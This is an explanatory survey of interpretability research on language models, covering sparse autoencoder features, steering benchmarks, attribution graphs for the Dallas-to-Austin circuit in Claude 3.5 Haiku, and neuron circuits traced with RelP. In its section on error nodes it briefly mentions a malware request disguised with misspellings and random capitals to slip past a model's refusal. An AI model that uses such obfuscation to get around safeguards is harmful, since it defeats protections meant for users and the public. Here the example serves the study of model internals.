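These percentages are less impressive than they look, because ablating the entire MLP does so much damage that almost any substitute will undo a large share of it. Bricken and colleagues reached similar figures by training a small MLP from scratch. The unrecovered part can matter a lot in a larger model, as the GPT-4 result in Sharkey and colleagues' review showed. SAE features also describe a layer's activations but not how the layer computes them, which is one reason some circuit researchers later turned to transcoders.

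### Different runs and random directions

If features are properties of the model, they should reappear in a second training run. Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer from a different random seed and gave it its own SAE. They then matched each feature in the first transformer to the feature in the second whose activations correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91.

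This suggests that features recur more reliably than neurons, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE's own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied that effect and found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as one of several showing that SAEs are highly sensitive to their settings and starting weights.

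Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. Real models may arrange their features differently from this artificial data, but the test shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

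In real models nobody knows the correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In some they froze the features' directions at random values or kept them close to those values. In others they froze the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These are their main results:

| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
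| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs could still learn a good deal. Some only had to keep each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves room for a component of length 0.6 in a new direction. Those with frozen directions could still learn when each feature should activate. The results therefore don't show that trained features are meaningless, only that high scores on these tests cannot establish that an SAE has found the model's own features.

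Bricken and colleagues had tried a different control: they shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. The results of the two controls are compatible, because a trained model's activations may contain enough structure to make many different sets of sparse directions readable, while a shuffled model's may not. If so, features could be easier to read than neurons without being the model's basic units.

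### Simple probes and steering baselines

Another way to judge features is to see whether they help with a practical task. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as positive sentiment. If SAEs separate a model's concepts cleanly, their features should make better probes. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues as part of their evidence that SAE features generalise poorly across tasks. In their own probing tests, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and partly trained ones scored 0.69, which suggests that training all of an SAE's parts adds little.

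Wu and colleagues reached a harsher verdict on steering in 2025 with a benchmark called AxBench. A language model writes a response while researchers steer it towards a concept, such as baseball. GPT-4o then rates the response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

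Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, as when a response mentions baseball in every sentence but ignores the question. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs, and that asking the model to include the concept worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the comparison was unfair to SAEs. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. Wu and colleagues also used automatic labels to choose a feature for each concept, and steered with the same strength for every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches and set the strength separately for each. SAE steering then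 performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but worse than prompting.

Their reply shows that bad labels were partly to blame. However, keeping the 50 best matches selects concepts for which the SAE has a good feature, while someone who wants to steer towards baseball needs a feature for baseball. The method also needs labelled examples, and a researcher who has those could use them to find a steering direction without an SAE. The best argument for SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, as with the different kinds of base64, and AxBench doesn't test this.

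### Features as groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, offer a middle way in which each feature is a short list of neurons that tend to be active together. They record the activations in an MLP as a table A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables:

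A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which specifies how much each neuron contributes to it. Each column of Y specifies how much of each feature one token contains. The numbers in Y can't be negative, so a token contains either some of a feature or none of it, but the numbers in Z can be, which is why the method is called "semi" nonnegative. An algorithm adjusts Z and Y in turn to bring ZY closer to A, and keeps only the largest entries in each feature.

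Suppose an MLP has three neurons, with a Monday feature of (1, 1, 0) and a Sunday feature of (1, 0, 1). A token with 2 units of Monday and no Sunday gives activations of (2, 2, 0), and a token with 3 units of Sunday and no Monday gives (3, 0, 3). The first neuron responds to both days, so it helps to represent a particular day only in combination with one of the others.

Shafran and colleagues found such groups in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the features for the seven days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has some of its own. To test this, they amplified groups of neurons in GPT-2 Large after the words "I think that". Amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Tuesday raised Tuesday's logit by only 0.5 but lowered every other day's by at least 2.2, so these neurons seem to work mostly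 by suppressing the other days. The pattern had exceptions, such as the Thursday neurons, which also slightly raised Wednesday's logit.

They see this as a reply to critics of feature splitting. If a model represents Monday and Tuesday by adding different neurons to a common core, a coarse method should find one weekday feature and a finer method several. The split would then reflect how the model combines its neurons, not only how SAEs are trained.

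Shafran and colleagues compared steering by trying seven strengths in both directions for each feature and keeping the best result. Their features steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B better than SAE features in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts about a concept and subtracts the average on neutral texts. The features detected concepts about as well as published SAEs and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. However, the researchers had trouble training these same-size SAEs and think more tuning would have improved them.

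A list of neurons is easier to check than an SAE direction, because a researcher can ablate the neurons directly and see whether the predicted effect disappears. But Shafran and colleagues tested at most 400 features per layer, while SAEs often have tens of thousands, and they don't know whether the method will work at that scale. Like SAE training, the algorithm may also give different results from different starting values, so researchers need to test whether the same neuron groups recur across runs.

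## A circuit built from features: from Dallas to Austin

Circuits are meant to show how a model combines features to reach an answer, which a list of labelled features doesn't. The early circuits in language models were built from attention heads instead. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", so that these attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, backup heads did the copying instead. The task is still a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*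 (2026) uses it partly because its circuit is so well understood. But a whole head can do many unrelated jobs on other text, and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs unexplained, although GPT-2 Small couldn't do the task once they ablated all the MLPs after the first.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built circuits from features instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps the features that led to one output token on one prompt, with a number for the strength of each connection.

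### Replacing the MLPs

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature helps to reproduce the output of only one MLP. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The estimated output of the MLP in layer k is

ŷₖ = D₁ₖf₁ + D₂ₖf₂ + … + Dₖₖfₖ

where fⱼ holds the activations of the features in layer j, and Dⱼₖ is the decoder that turns them into a contribution to layer k. Training penalises active features, as it does for an SAE, but the penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it should shrink strong activations less than the L1 penalty does. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

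Ameisen and colleagues wanted cross-layer features because models often repeat a step over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it can leave out interactions that occur in the model. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another, and if the model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

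A replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues built one from an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. The figure may not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model).

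### From the replacement model to a graph

A model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes at each layer and token to correct the transcoder's mistakes. They also freeze two components at their values in the original model: the attention patterns, which determine how much information each head takes from each earlier token, and the normalisers that rescale the residual stream.

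The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features are right. The error nodes correct for the transcoder's errors, so the outputs would match even if the transcoder were very bad.

The corrections also make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph's edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its direct connections to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. This is an attribution score, but for direct effects in the local replacement model it is exact and not an approximation.

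In an invented example, a Texas feature activates only if its total input is above 1. A Dallas feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature contributes 0.6, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total is 2.3, so the Texas feature activates. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.3 and the Texas feature would not activate.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. They then calculate each node's influence on the output over all possible paths. Suppose Texas supplies 30% of the input to the "Austin" logit directly. It also supplies half the input to a "say Austin" feature, which in turn supplies 40% of the input to the logit. The influence of Texas is then

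0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5

The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and nearly all the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, it left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236.

Finally, the researchers read the remaining features and group those that play the same role into what they call supernodes. In one example, the model has to give an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter, D, matters here, so the researchers treat the three as one unit. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

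### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku predicts "Austin" with 98% probability. It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. We can't tell which from the labels of the active features, because features for Texas might well activate on "Dallas" in either case.

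Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features into six groups. Three correspond to words in the prompt: "capital", "state" and "Dallas". The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact English word and another that responds to equivalents in several languages. The "Texas" group contains features for subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government, but none that are specific to Dallas or Austin. The last two groups are defined mainly by the output they promote: the names of capitals for "say a capital", and the single token "Austin" for "say Austin".

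The graph contains three main routes to the answer:

- The Dallas features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the Texas features, which raise the logit of "Austin".
- The "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features, which also raise it.
- The Dallas features activate the "say Austin" features through a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

The first two routes affect the logit both directly and through the "say Austin" group. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku takes two genuine steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but also uses a shortcut in parallel.

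The researchers tested the circuit in the original model by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that were not capitals. The model therefore seems to identify the state separately from working out that the answer should be a capital.

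### Swapping Texas for another state

If the model uses the Texas features to choose a capital, replacing them with another state's features should change the answer. To find features for California, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas group to −2 times its normal activation and activated the California group. They repeated this with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

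| City in the second prompt | Group that replaced Texas | Steering strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still contained "Dallas" each time, so the changed answers are good evidence that the model uses the Texas features to choose the capital. If those features were only a by-product of a memorised answer, replacing them should have had little effect. Places other than US states needed much stronger steering, perhaps because their features fit this circuit less well.

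The swap doesn't show that the shortcut is weak, though. At −2 times its normal activation, the Texas group pushes against "Austin", which could overwhelm any support from the shortcut. Setting the group to zero would be a fairer test. But Ameisen and colleagues found that setting a group to zero was often not enough to change a model's output meaningfully, and they suspect that their feature groups capture only part of each mechanism. If so, "Austin" might remain the model's output because of the shortcut or because of a part of the Texas step that the group misses.

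Some of the evidence from interventions is also not fully independent of the graph. The researchers apply each change over a chosen range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so direct effects on features within the range have to match the graph, even if the model would normally behave differently. The informative results are the indirect effects in later layers and, above all, the changes in the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues consider the most important evidence.

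This one prompt also can't show how often models combine facts without writing out the steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this by having models immediately answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Claude Opus 4 got 31% of the two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. The models can often reach the answer, but researchers would have to examine their internal workings to learn whether they first identify an intermediate fact, like Texas in the Dallas example.

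### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the Dallas graph as one of the successes, and say that even the successful graphs reveal only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The Dallas circuit is therefore evidence that Haiku can work this way, but not that most of its answers have an explanation this clear.

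Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models' internal vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short chains of features are more trustworthy than long ones.

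Error nodes can also make a graph useless. When someone disguised a request for malware with misspellings and random capitals, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Another problem is that the graphs normally show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. The absence of active "can't answer" features helps explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the graph for that question doesn't show it. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

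### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why an attention head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word.

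The gap is more serious when attention does the difficult part of a task. Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to features on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. After further investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features that seem to play a crucial role, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

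The 2022 circuit for "Mary" and "John" would have the same problem. Its most interesting step steers the name movers away from "John" by changing their attention patterns. With those patterns frozen, a graph could show a name mover copying "Mary" but not how the earlier heads had directed it there. Wang and colleagues left the opposite gap, explaining the attention heads but not the MLPs.

### A circuit made of labels

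The graph's edges are calculated, but the researchers' explanation of them depends on how people interpret the features. Someone has to name each feature, group related features and choose which part of the graph to present. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

Their study of addition shows how easily people can mislabel a feature. One feature active on 36 + 59 responded to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9, but its activity on ordinary text had suggested that it stood for sums ending in 5. Under that wrong label, 27 + 38 should also activate the feature, but under the correct one it should not. The researchers could find the mistake because they could test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, whereas nobody can list every text about Texas to check a Texas feature.

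Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest, as the base64 features were. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" node would therefore have to combine several features, and different ones might be active on different prompts. Some features are also polysemantic. In the graph for a question about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in the group representing him responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

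In the Dallas circuit, the labels matter most for the Texas group. If one of its features really stood for Austin, perhaps because it responded to articles about the state government there, inhibiting the group would remove the answer itself, and the supposed two steps might be only one. The researchers judged that none of the Texas features was specific to Austin, but they based this on a limited sample of text. The interventions reduce the risk of this mistake. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model stopped naming capitals, so the Texas group does not seem to produce "Austin" by itself. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

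### Graphs for other models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, but they can now make similar graphs for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that members of the company's fellowship programme wrote with Decode Research. Given a model and its trained transcoders, the library calculates the edges, displays the graph in a browser and lets users change features to see how the output changes. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive version and has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire.

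Training the transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they estimate about 3,800 hours for a transcoder with 5 million features. Researchers can skip this training by using published transcoders. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin used a published set with 16,384 features per MLP layer to study which features tend to be active together in two small Gemma 3 models.

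Researchers can also make attribution graphs without a transcoder by using the model's own neurons as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons whose weak activations they had set to zero, and the features were substantially better on all their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. The researchers still expected graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of interesting insights.

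## The same circuit traced in neurons

Researchers who traced circuits through features mostly assumed that circuits of raw neurons would be too large to use. In a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B could be about as small and as accurate as circuits of SAE features. They argue that neurons had done worse in earlier work because of which numbers researchers treated as neurons and how they scored them.

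### Before or after the output projection

Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that the model adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons themselves, taking their activations before the output projection multiplies them by the output weights.

The output projection spreads each neuron's activation over many coordinates. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 adds 0.6, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 to the four coordinates of the output. A circuit made of neurons can keep this effect with one unit, but one made of output coordinates needs all four, and could need thousands in a model the size of Llama. The output also lacks the privileged basis that the hidden layer has.

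Switching from the output to the hidden layer, with the same scoring method, made circuits about 100 times smaller. The highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

### Scoring neurons with RelP

To build a circuit, Arora and colleagues score every neuron by attribution and keep the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients with ten backward passes, but the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed the same method independently in *RelP* (2025), and Arora and colleagues use their name for it.

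RelP has four steps. The researcher runs the model on a sentence and on a comparison sentence, and records the neuron activations. The next step is to choose a quantity to explain, such as the difference between two logits. A backward pass from that quantity then gives each neuron a coefficient ρ, which replaces the gradient. Finally, the neuron's score is

score = (a − a′) × ρ

where a is its activation on the sentence and a′ is its activation on the comparison. If there is no comparison sentence, a′ is zero.

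The coefficient differs from an ordinary gradient because RelP treats some of the model's multipliers as constants during the backward pass:

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / s | Freezes s, the normaliser |
| Swish | x × sigmoid(x) | Freezes sigmoid(x) |
| Attention | Sum of attention weight × value | Freezes the attention weights |
| Gating | Product of two weighted sums | Halves the gradient |

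Freezing avoids some misleading gradients. At x = −1.28, for example, Swish gives −0.28, its lowest value. The curve is flat there, so its gradient is zero and ordinary attribution gives x no credit. RelP freezes sigmoid(x) at 0.22 and gives x a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, equal to Swish's output. Integrated gradients would give the same score, but only by averaging the gradient at many points.

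The gate needs a separate rule because it multiplies two sums that both depend on the input. Suppose the input is a single number x = 1, the gate's sum is 2x and the other sum is 3x. With sigmoid(2) frozen at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. But the gradient multiplied by x is 10.56, twice as much, because it counts x's effect through each sum separately. Without halving the gradient at each gate, the attribution to a path through ten gated MLPs would be 1,024 times too large.

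RelP changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same and the graph needs no error nodes. But because RelP freezes the attention weights, the graph doesn't show how the model computes them, and Anthropic's graphs have the same limitation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of "Mary and John" sentences by comparing its scores with the effects of actually patching each component. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for scores from ordinary gradients. On circuits of SAE features in a small model, Pythia-70M, RelP and integrated gradients gave comparable faithfulness, but RelP was faster.

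RelP's advantage also depends on the units that make up the circuit. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a public benchmark whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. On Llama 3.1, RelP and a simpler method based on ordinary gradients both averaged 0.08. The evidence for using RelP on neurons therefore comes mainly from the tests with neurons.

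### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit, the researchers ablate neurons in the original model, using averages instead of zeros. They need a number m for how strongly the model favours the right answer. For "The parents", m is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The two scores are

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the result for the whole model, m(∅) is the result with every neuron ablated, m(C) is the result with only the circuit left intact, and m(M∖C) is the result with only the circuit ablated. Each m is an average over the test sentences. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so despite its name, a lower completeness score is better.

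Suppose the whole model gives a difference of 4.0 and ablating every neuron reduces it to 0.5. The circuit alone gives 3.3, and everything except the circuit gives 0.85. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

completeness = (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1

Faithfulness can exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out neurons that push towards "is", the circuit alone might give 4.7 and score 1.2.

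The second score, completeness, is needed because of backups like those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. If other neurons can also produce "are", completeness will be far above 0.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

The main test is subject-verb agreement. It has four tasks, each made from a sentence template:

| Task | Sentence and verb | Comparison and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents / are | The parent / is |
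| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

For each task, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the circuit. With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of Llama's neurons, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

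Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without comparison sentences, which ordinary text doesn't provide. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates, and came close to SAE features. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one model or on matched pairs of sentences.

The comparison used public SAEs from a collection called Llama Scope, so it doesn't show how well the best possible SAEs would do. RelP helped the SAEs trained on MLP outputs only slightly and those trained on the residual stream not at all, so a scoring method designed for features might put SAEs ahead again. But the comparison favoured SAEs in one way, because feature circuits could include an uninterpretable error term as a node.

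Agreement is also an easy test for a small circuit, because the score depends on two verb forms and the relevant information is whether one noun is singular or plural. Explaining a paragraph of reasoning could take far more neurons. Attention heads are not nodes in these circuits, so they all keep running while the researchers ablate neurons, and the 200 neurons are enough only under that condition.

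The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. In a separate test that began with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, reaching a faithfulness of over 80% took about 100,000 edges, an average of 100 per neuron. A person could inspect a list of 200 neurons, but could not read a diagram with 100,000 edges.

### Dallas in Llama

Arora and colleagues then returned to the question about Dallas, which Anthropic's researchers had studied in Haiku using features. They wrote 50 questions of the same form and traced them in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits.

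Arora and colleagues picked 23 of these neurons by hand because their labels, from Transluce's database, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had used for Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Arora and colleagues find the match striking because both the model and the units are different.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose the neurons. Among 257 neurons with varied labels, it may not be hard to find a few for each group. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The six groups leave out the other 234 neurons, which are 91% of the circuit.

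Steering provides better evidence. The researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's most likely next token. Every group except "state" could change it, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama still named a state capital, but the wrong one. The same thing happened in Haiku when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features. But the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group, so each group had several chances to produce an effect.

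The neuron L23/N8079- has the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, and its label describes the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 in all 50 questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues, by contrast, had found no task in GPT-2 XL where patching one neuron changed the answer.

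The wrong answer, "Texas", suggests that Llama had already identified the state and that the neuron helps it get from the state to its capital. If Llama had memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin, there would be no obvious reason for it to answer "Texas" when one neuron changed. The result doesn't show whether the neuron does anything else, because all 50 questions are about state capitals. Steering it on questions about the capitals of countries, or on sentences unrelated to geography, could show how specific it is.

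They also removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand. These neurons, each in a different layer, appeared in every dataset and at many tokens, so they didn't seem to carry information about any particular task. Removing them makes a circuit easier to read, but they may still be needed to produce the answer. Ablating them while leaving the other neurons intact would show how much the explanation omits.

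### Neurons for the last digit

Addition offers a test that depends less on labels. Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They measured this by the chance that a neuron has a higher attribution on a random sum ending in a given digit than on one ending in any other digit. A value near 1 or 0 means the neuron's attribution distinguishes that digit well, while 0.5 means it doesn't distinguish it at all.

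For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. The best neuron for sums ending in 2 scored 0.998. As a check, the researchers repeated the search for remainders that should play no part in decimal addition, such as the remainder after dividing by 3. Those scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the last-digit neurons are very unlikely to be chance matches from searching through many neurons.

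These neurons would have been hard to find by their labels. For example, one neuron that tracks sums ending in 7 has a label about years in texts on American presidents or historical timelines. The example years in the label end in 7, but a reader would have no reason to connect them with arithmetic. Someone who picked neurons by their labels, as in the Dallas case, would probably have discarded this one.

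The agreement circuits have the same problem. The automatic label for the positive pole of L17/N4140 mentions words for qualities or categories, but when the researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, they found plural nouns in several languages, which an agreement circuit needs to detect.

### Small circuits and readable neurons

A circuit can be small even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. Faithfulness and completeness measure whether researchers have found the right neurons for a task, not whether anyone can describe them. The finding about size therefore answers the argument for features based on size, but not the one based on interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues had judged features more interpretable, but Arora and colleagues object that the comparison never included unaltered neurons.

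*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory write-up of about 20 hours of work, also objects that the account of the Dallas circuit relies on a small set of readable neurons that the researchers selected by hand. In its tests on Gemma-2-2B, most neurons looked polysemantic and each was active on roughly 10 to 25% of tokens, but a few had large effects. Changing the 100 neurons with the highest attribution shifted a logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In another test, patching one neuron raised the probability of "Sacramento" from almost zero to 15.4% on a prompt that favoured "Austin".

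The high-attribution neurons in Gemma also had sharper activation peaks than average, and their patterns were often easier to follow across several similar prompts. This suggests that researchers may be able to use a polysemantic neuron without one label for everything it does, if they can say what it contributes to the task at hand. The evidence so far comes from one base model and a handful of prompts.

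### Grouping and labelling without people

Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand is hard to repeat for every prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work in *ADAG*. Their system traces circuits with RelP as before, then describes each neuron by its role in the computation and groups neurons with similar roles.

Each neuron gets two lists of numbers for each prompt. The first estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation. The second estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. Ordinary labels are based on the tokens where a neuron activates, but the tokens that caused the activation may come much earlier in the prompt. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers.

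To compare two neurons, the system measures the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, sets any negative value to zero, and combines the two as

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 get a combined similarity of 0.72. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and −0.7 respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions, and they get 0. An ordinary average would give them 0.1, and might put a neuron that promotes "Austin" in the same group as one that suppresses it. The system averages these combined similarities over all the prompts on which both neurons appear. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into groups, though people still have to choose how many.

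The system then describes each group's two lists and scores the descriptions with an adapted version of OpenAI's method for single neurons. On eight groups that people had put together from the Dallas circuit, the automatic and human descriptions of inputs scored about the same, averaging 0.77 and 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human ones 0.65. As in Transluce's comparison, though, the automatic method had the advantage of many attempts, here 20 for each group.

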